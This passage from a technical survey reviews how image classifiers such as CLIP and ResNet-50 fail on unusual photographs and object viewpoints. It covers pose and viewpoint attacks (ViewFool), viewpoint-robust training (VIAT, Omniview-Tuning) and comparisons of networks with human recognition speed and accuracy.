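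| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 75.75% | 0.21% |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 75.75% | 9.64% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Captioned internet pictures | 63.35% | 32.69% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Captioned internet pictures | 75.03% | 71.28% |

The two middle rows make the fairest comparison, because both models use the same size of vision transformer and neither was used to filter the images. CLIP scores 12 points lower on ImageNet but 23 points higher on ImageNet-A. Going from the smaller CLIP model to the larger one adds another 39 points, so model size also has a large effect.

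Li and colleagues cite an even higher score of 83.7% for EfficientNet-L2, a large network trained with a huge number of extra images. By 2021, that score was already close to the 90% estimated for people. They warn, however, that training images collected from the internet may share sources with the ImageNet-A photographs. If a model was trained on some of the test photographs, or near-copies of them, its score overstates how well it classifies new ones.

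Further training on ImageNet can undo part of CLIP's advantage. When Chopra and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller CLIP model on ImageNet, its accuracy rose to 74.86% on ImageNet but fell from 32.69% to 22.47% on ImageNet-A. WiSE-FT, a fine-tuning method that keeps the weights close to their original values, avoided nearly all of this loss, scoring 70.20% on ImageNet and 32.60% on ImageNet-A.

### Adversarial training on natural images

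Standard adversarial training doesn't help networks classify unusual photographs, and there is little reason to expect it to, because it doesn't show them images such as a stingray on a beach. Hendrycks and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A and measured 1.68% accuracy, compared with 2.17% for the ordinary one. Both figures are too close to zero to show how much harm adversarial training does.

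The effect is clearer in CLIP because it starts from a higher level. Chopra and colleagues compared several ways of fine-tuning the smaller CLIP model on ImageNet. The five rows after the original show earlier methods or plain fine-tuning, and GRACE is their own method. The attack has an L-infinity bound of 4/255.

| Version of CLIP ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | ImageNet under attack | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
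| Original | 63.35% | 0.00% | 32.69% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 74.86% | 0.00% | 22.47% |
| TeCoA | 52.54% | 24.40% | 5.11% |
| FARE | 47.38% | 13.94% | 5.97% |
| PMG-AFT | 58.20% | 26.80% | 8.22% |
| LAAT | 55.46% | 21.54% | 12.23% |
| GRACE | 74.21% | 25.44% | 20.02% |

The four earlier adversarial methods improved robustness to perturbations, but they lost between 63% and 84% of the original model's accuracy on ImageNet-A, whose photographs were already the hardest to classify. On ordinary photographs, they lost between 8% and 25%.

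GRACE avoids most of this damage. It freezes the original weights, trains only small additions to them, and penalises the model when an attack changes its internal representation of an image. Its accuracy on ImageNet-A is only about 2 points below that of plain fine-tuning, so most of its drop in accuracy comes from fine-tuning on ImageNet rather than from adversarial training. The robust accuracies may be too high, because Chopra and colleagues tested with only APGD-CE, one of AutoAttack's four attacks.

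Adversarial examples can improve a classifier when they are added to the clean training images, as in AdvProp. In Li and colleagues' comparison, AdvProp raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 38.09% to 44.70%.

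## Familiar objects seen from unusual angles

A network that recognises a school bus from the front may fail when the same bus lies on its side, even though nobody has altered the bus or the picture. Computer graphics make such failures easy to find, because a program can render an object in any pose and check the network's answer. Using a plain background also isolates the effect of the pose, whereas ImageNet-A's photographs combine it with the effects of clutter and unusual settings.

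### Turning a school bus in simulation

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3 on 3D computer models of familiar objects. They bought about 100 models and kept the 30 most realistic, each from a different class found in traffic, such as school buses and traffic lights. Inception-v3 correctly labelled 83% of the pictures showing these objects from common angles, compared with 77% on ImageNet, so the pictures' artificial look was not a serious problem.

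Six numbers describe an object's pose. Three give its position (left or right, up or down, near or far), and three give its yaw (rotation about the vertical axis), pitch (tipping forwards or backwards) and roll (tipping sideways). The researchers drew all six at random, many times for each object. For the median object, the network gave the right label in only 3.09% of poses. Brighter or darker lighting made little difference.

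The remaining 97% overstates the problem because it includes views that nobody can recognise, and those aren't adversarial examples. The object's centre always stayed in the frame, but the object could be very far away or partly cut off, and most correct answers came from poses close to the camera. People can still recognise many of the misclassified views.

To find out how small a change could cause an error, the researchers started from random poses that the network had labelled correctly and changed one pose parameter at a time. The table gives median results.

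| What changed | New values that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% change in the object's size in the picture |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.3° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.0° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.2° |

Only about 3% of poses gave the right answer, so many of the starting poses probably lay near the edge of a small region of correct answers. These figures therefore don't mean that a bus seen from the front becomes unrecognisable after a turn of 8 degrees. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) later found that five newer networks still recognised 91% to 100% of objects rotated 10 degrees from upright.

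Alcorn and colleagues could also push the network towards a chosen wrong label. They estimated the gradient by moving each pose parameter slightly in both directions, rendering both pictures and comparing the losses. Starting from a promising random pose, this method produced the chosen label in 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for random search. They picked the targets from the 50 most common wrong labels for each object, since an object with fixed colours and shape can't be made to look like everything.

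The poses that fooled Inception-v3 with high confidence also fooled two other ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet 99.9% of the time and ResNet-50 99.4%. AlexNet's failure rate is weak evidence of transfer, because it also misclassified 99.67% of random poses. ResNet-50 gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 27.7% of cases, which is more informative because there were 999 possible wrong labels. The detector YOLOv3, which was trained on a different set of photographs, failed on 75.5% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3.

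### Six numbers against 150,528

A small camera movement can change a picture far more than the usual norm bounds allow. Suppose a bright bus, 100 pixels high with pixel values of 0.9, stands in front of a dark background with values of 0.1. If the camera turns so that the bus moves 10 pixels sideways, 1,000 pixels at one end go from dark to bright and 1,000 at the other end go from bright to dark. With three colour channels, 6,000 values each change by 0.8, so the L-infinity distance is 0.8, or 51 times the usual ImageNet bound of 4/255. The L2 distance is 0.8 × √6,000, or about 62, while a perturbation that changes all 150,528 values by 4/255 has an L2 norm of only about 6.

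Walking around the bus changes the image even more, because it reveals surfaces that no edit to the first photograph could supply. The label stays the same because it describes the object, which hasn't changed.

All views of one object form a six-dimensional surface in the space of images. The box of images within 4/255 of a photograph contains only the tiny part of this surface where the camera has hardly moved. A network could classify every image in that box correctly and still mislabel the bus from the side, so we cannot infer anything about other views from high robust accuracy or a certificate at 4/255.

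The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) places pose attacks on the boundary between adversarial robustness and generalisation to unfamiliar data, and notes that the attacker may change the pose by any amount. Researchers therefore need a different limit, such as a range of camera positions from which people can still recognise the object.

### Rotated objects in real photographs

ObjectNet (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) tests recognition in real photographs with varied object rotations, camera viewpoints and backgrounds. In *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes. It scored 85.6% on ImageNet photographs and 35.9% on ObjectNet.

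ObjectNet varies three things at once, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the drop of 50 percentage points comes from rotation. We also can't find the worst view of a particular object from a fixed set of photographs, because that requires searching through pictures of the object from every candidate position.

### How ViewFool searches for bad viewpoints

Alcorn and colleagues could search only over objects for which they had a 3D computer model. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, extended the search to real objects by learning a model from photographs. Their method has four steps:

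1. **Learn the object.** Take 100 pictures from different positions and train a neural radiance field (NeRF) on them. This is a small network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To draw one pixel, a program follows a ray from the camera and adds up the colours along it. If the first point on the ray blocks 60% of the light and the second blocks the rest, the pixel is 60% the first colour and 40% the second.
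2. **Describe a range of viewpoints.** Give each of the six camera parameters a bell curve with a mean and a spread, and squeeze the results into fixed limits. The researchers let the camera turn all the way around the object but limited the other angles and the distances.
3. **Test some viewpoints.** Draw 50 viewpoints from these curves, render each picture and record the classifier's loss.
4. **Move the curves.** Shift the means towards viewpoints with a high loss, adjust the spreads, and repeat steps 3 and 4 for 100 rounds.

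For example, suppose a viewpoint 5 degrees to the left of the mean gives a loss of 4, and one 5 degrees to the right gives a loss of 1. The average of loss times offset is (4 × −5 + 1 × 5)/2 = −7.5, so the mean moves left. This estimate needs only the classifier's outputs. Computing the exact gradient would have taken more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory for a 400-by-400-pixel image.

The search looks for the distribution of viewpoints p that maximises

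average loss over viewpoints drawn from p + λ · H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. An average can't exceed the highest value in it, so without the second term the best distribution would shrink to a single worst viewpoint. Such a point is of little use in practice, because nobody can hold a camera in exactly the right place and the learned model differs slightly from the real object.

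Dong and colleagues tested the method on 100 computer models of objects, using λ = 0.01. The table gives the share of pictures each network misclassified.

| Pictures | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| The pictures used to train the NeRF | 19.3% | 20.7% |
| Random viewpoints within the limits | 54.0% | 47.5% |
| Viewpoints drawn from the learned distribution | 88.8% | 82.1% |
| The centre of the distribution, drawn by the NeRF | 98% | 92% |
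| The same viewpoint, showing the original object | 91% | 88% |

Unlike random pixel noise, random viewpoints fooled both networks about half the time. Viewpoints vary along only six dimensions, and the regions where the networks fail are large, so a random viewpoint is likely to fall in one.

The entropy term widened the typical spread in yaw from 4.6 to 21.6 degrees, as intended, while the misclassification rate across the distribution fell only from 92.0% to 88.8%. The failures therefore cover broad regions rather than isolated points.

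The researchers then photographed eight real objects with a phone, found a bad viewpoint for each, and filmed the object from around that position. ResNet-50 misclassified between 81% and 100% of the frames for seven of them, labelling a school bus as a harmonica and a pineapple as a plate. It made no errors on the eighth, an orange, presumably because an orange looks much the same from every side. Alcorn and colleagues had also found that ball-like objects were far easier for the network to recognise.

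Viewpoints that fool one network often fool others. Those found for ResNet-50 fooled nine other classifiers between 60% and 90% of the time, with the lowest rate for the Swin-B transformer. In later tests by Ruan and colleagues, random viewpoints fooled Swin-B only 19.9% of the time. The objects may have been different, but the gap suggests that the viewpoints do transfer and that the high rates aren't just due to classifiers failing on any unusual view.

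Dong and colleagues collected 10,000 of the ResNet-50 views into a test set, ImageNet-V. Most of the 40 classifiers they tried scored 70% to 80% on ordinary views of the same objects, but the highest score on ImageNet-V was 49.85%, from a large vision transformer. Like ImageNet-A, the set is probably biased against ResNet-50 and similar networks.

### Training on the worst viewpoints

Alcorn and colleagues tried to fix this by adding misclassified poses to the training data. AlexNet's error rate on random poses of the 30 training objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven new objects it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had learned to recognize the training objects from all sides, but this helped little with other objects of the same kinds.

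Ruan and colleagues got much better results with more objects and a more varied attack. They built 3D models of 1,000 objects, ten for each of 100 ImageNet classes, and used nine from each class for training. Their method, viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT), works like ordinary adversarial training, except that the inner attack searches for viewpoints instead of pixel changes.

An object can have several separate regions of bad viewpoints, and a single bell curve covers only one, so the researchers used a mixture of 15 curves. They also noticed that bad viewpoints are similar within a class, so the angles that fool the network on one sofa tend to fool it on another. During training they often rendered one object from the viewpoints found for another in its class, which kept the examples varied. To save time, they repeated the search for only one object per class in each pass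 through the data.

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet photographs and on the worst viewpoints of objects that the networks hadn't seen in training.

| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, worst viewpoints | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, worst viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 85.60% | 8.98% | 92.88% | 29.10% |
| With common views of the models | 85.76% | 19.30% | 92.78% | 46.48% |
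| With random views of the models | 85.82% | 33.52% | 92.78% | 67.34% |
| VIAT | 85.70% | 59.61% | 92.56% | 83.13% |

The gain came with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs, unlike gains from adversarial training against pixel changes. The extra images show how the objects really look, so the network can learn from them without losing useful features.

However, very little of the improvement carried over to real photographs. VIAT raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on ObjectNet from 35.92% to 37.39%, and on CO3D, a set of videos of everyday objects, from 64.68% to 66.04%. On ImageNet-V, which also uses rendered images but of different objects, accuracy rose from 28.15% to 38.96%. The network had probably learned, in part, how this collection of 3D models looks when rendered, and 900 training objects cover little of the variety of real ones.

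*Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a longer paper on the same method, adds a certified radius for viewpoint changes. Certificates are therefore possible for this kind of failure if the limit applies to the camera's viewpoint instead of the pixels.

### Omniview-Tuning and its side effects

VIAT takes a lot of computation because it has to learn a renderable model of every object and search for new viewpoints during training. In *Omniview-Tuning*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) looked for a method that needs less computation for CLIP and similar models. They assembled 4.6 million captioned pictures of about 100,000 objects from 3D models and videos of real things. A vision-language model wrote the captions, but it often misidentified objects seen from odd angles, so the researchers gave it the correct category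 first.

The training is designed to give all views of an object similar embeddings. For each object, it computes a weighted average of the embeddings, finds the five views furthest from this average, and moves them closer to it. Moving only these outliers leaves most of CLIP's existing embeddings undisturbed. The original weights stay frozen, and only a small set of added weights is trained, about 4% of the total in the smallest CLIP model.

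The table shows the results for two versions of OpenCLIP, an openly available reproduction of CLIP.

| Test | ViT-B/32 before | ViT-B/32 after | ViT-L/14 before | ViT-L/14 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.5% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.8% | 65.0% | 83.7% | 79.2% |
| ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions) | 61.0% | 50.3% | 74.5% | 71.3% |
| ImageNet-V | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.7% | 72.2% |
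| ImageNet-V+, a larger successor | 37.1% | 59.5% | 53.2% | 69.8% |
| OOD-CV, photographs of unusual poses | 46.9% | 52.8% | 52.4% | 57.3% |

The largest gains were on ImageNet-V+, but they are also the least reliable, because the training data include the collection of 1,000 3D models that apparently supplied the objects for that test. The gains of 5 to 6 points on OOD-CV are better evidence, but not every network improved. MetaCLIP ViT-L/14, which was stronger to begin with, fell from 58.9% to 57.0% accuracy on OOD-CV's unusual poses.

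The paper calls the losses elsewhere minimal. That is fair for the larger OpenCLIP model, but the smaller one lost almost 11 points on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R. The small gain on ImageNet doesn't offset those losses, because the fine-tuning data included ImageNet's training photographs.

### Does training against small perturbations help?

Training against small perturbations doesn't seem to help networks recognize objects from unusual viewpoints, and it makes CLIP worse at it. Dong and colleagues tested 40 classifiers on ImageNet-V and report that the three adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks did poorly.

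*Omniview-Tuning* compares four versions of CLIP's image encoder by using each in LLaVA, an open vision-language model, to describe pictures. Two of them, TeCoA and FARE, were adversarially fine-tuned to resist pixel changes. The table gives the share of descriptions that came close enough in meaning to the correct label.

| Image encoder in LLaVA-7B | Ordinary photographs | Photographs of unusual poses | ImageNet-V+ |
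|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.1% | 53.6% | 25.5% |
| TeCoA | 58.9% | 41.6% | 11.6% |
| FARE | 58.9% | 45.9% | 15.8% |
| Omniview-Tuning | 59.5% | 53.6% | 31.9% |

The adversarially trained encoders lost only 2 points on ordinary photographs but 8 to 12 on unusual poses. The tests of CLIP on ImageNet-A showed the same pattern. Adversarial training covers only small pixel changes to each image, and other views of an object differ by far more than that. The training therefore doesn't prepare the network for those views, and it may make the network discard details that would have helped. Omniview-Tuning improved results on the rendered images in this test but not on the real photographs.

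### Views that hide the object

Some views are difficult because they contain too little information. A painting seen exactly from the side is a thin line, and people may not recognise it either. In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) call these accidental viewpoints and distinguish them from views that show the object clearly but are rare in training data.

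The researchers studied nine widely used image models, including CLIP. For each view of an object, they computed an instability score, which is the average distance between the model's output for that view and its outputs for neighbouring views. A high score means that a slight camera movement changes the model's output a lot. They labelled the 3% of views with the highest scores as unstable and sorted these into accidental and unfamiliar views by grouping similar outputs.

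| CLIP's accuracy | Stable views | Unfamiliar views | Accidental views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered household products, right label among the top five | 68.7% | 42.6% | 3.0% |
| Videos of everyday objects, right label first | 78.6% | 68.5% | 48.4% |

Only the errors on unfamiliar views clearly count as adversarial examples. However, the automatic sorting agreed with one person's hand labels of 2,000 views 78% of the time on average, and only 69% of the time for CLIP.

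The nine models largely disagreed about which unfamiliar views were unstable. For an average pair, both models flagged only 12% of the views that either flagged. This doesn't contradict the strong transfer in ViewFool, because a model can be wrong without being unstable. For example, it can give an overturned chair the same wrong label from every nearby angle.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's output alone whether a view was unstable. It was right 82% to 97% of the time on the product images and 72% to 77% on the videos. A robot could use such a warning to move its camera and look again.

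### How people cope, and how long they need

Ollikka and colleagues compared people with networks on 51 objects, shown without a background. They used an upright view of each object and a rotated view that EfficientNet, a strong classifier, labelled correctly. Where they could find one, they added a rotated view that EfficientNet got wrong. EfficientNet fails on 14.5% of random rotations, compared with 97% for Inception-v3 in 2018, though the earlier test also varied distance and position.

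Participants chose between the right label and a plausible wrong one taken from EfficientNet's predictions, so guessing would score 50%. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another twelve saw it for 150 milliseconds, with flickering coloured noise after each picture. Participants also did the test without a time limit. The researchers gave the same choices to five image classifiers and seven vision-language models.

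| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP, a successor to CLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

The table overstates the gap between networks and people, because nearly half of the rotated views had fooled EfficientNet. But a gap remains even on the rotated views that EfficientNet got right, where the five classifiers averaged only 80.0% and people with enough time were almost perfect.

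With only 40 milliseconds, people did about as badly as the classifiers, but they made different mistakes. The researchers measured this with error consistency,

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. Two observers who are each right 70% of the time would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 79%, κ is 0.5. The classifiers' errors were significantly more consistent with each other than with people's. All five classifiers mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people saw from the overall shape that it was a stretcher. People in a hurry were more likely to confuse a jellyfish with a lampshade, which has a similar outline.

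People took two seconds on average when they had no time limit. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the brain might use extra time to gather more evidence, or to send signals back from later visual areas to earlier ones. Brain studies suggest that signals travel mostly forwards for about the first 80 milliseconds, so the noise after 40 milliseconds could prevent this feedback. Eye movements can explain only part of the benefit, because accuracy had already risen by 19 points at 150 milliseconds. The five image classifiers process every picture in a fixed number of steps, so extra time wouldn't improve their accuracy.

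Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, almost matching people, so at least some neural networks can handle unusual poses. The results don't show why it did so well. Vision-language models receive both labels along with the picture and may compare how well each fits, but so could GPT-4o and Claude. Gemini may also have learned from different data, such as more views of each object. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier and are several generations old, so their scores are a baseline for newer ones. Choosing between two labels is also easier than naming an object unaided, so Gemini's score doesn't mean it would have named nearly every rotated object correctly.
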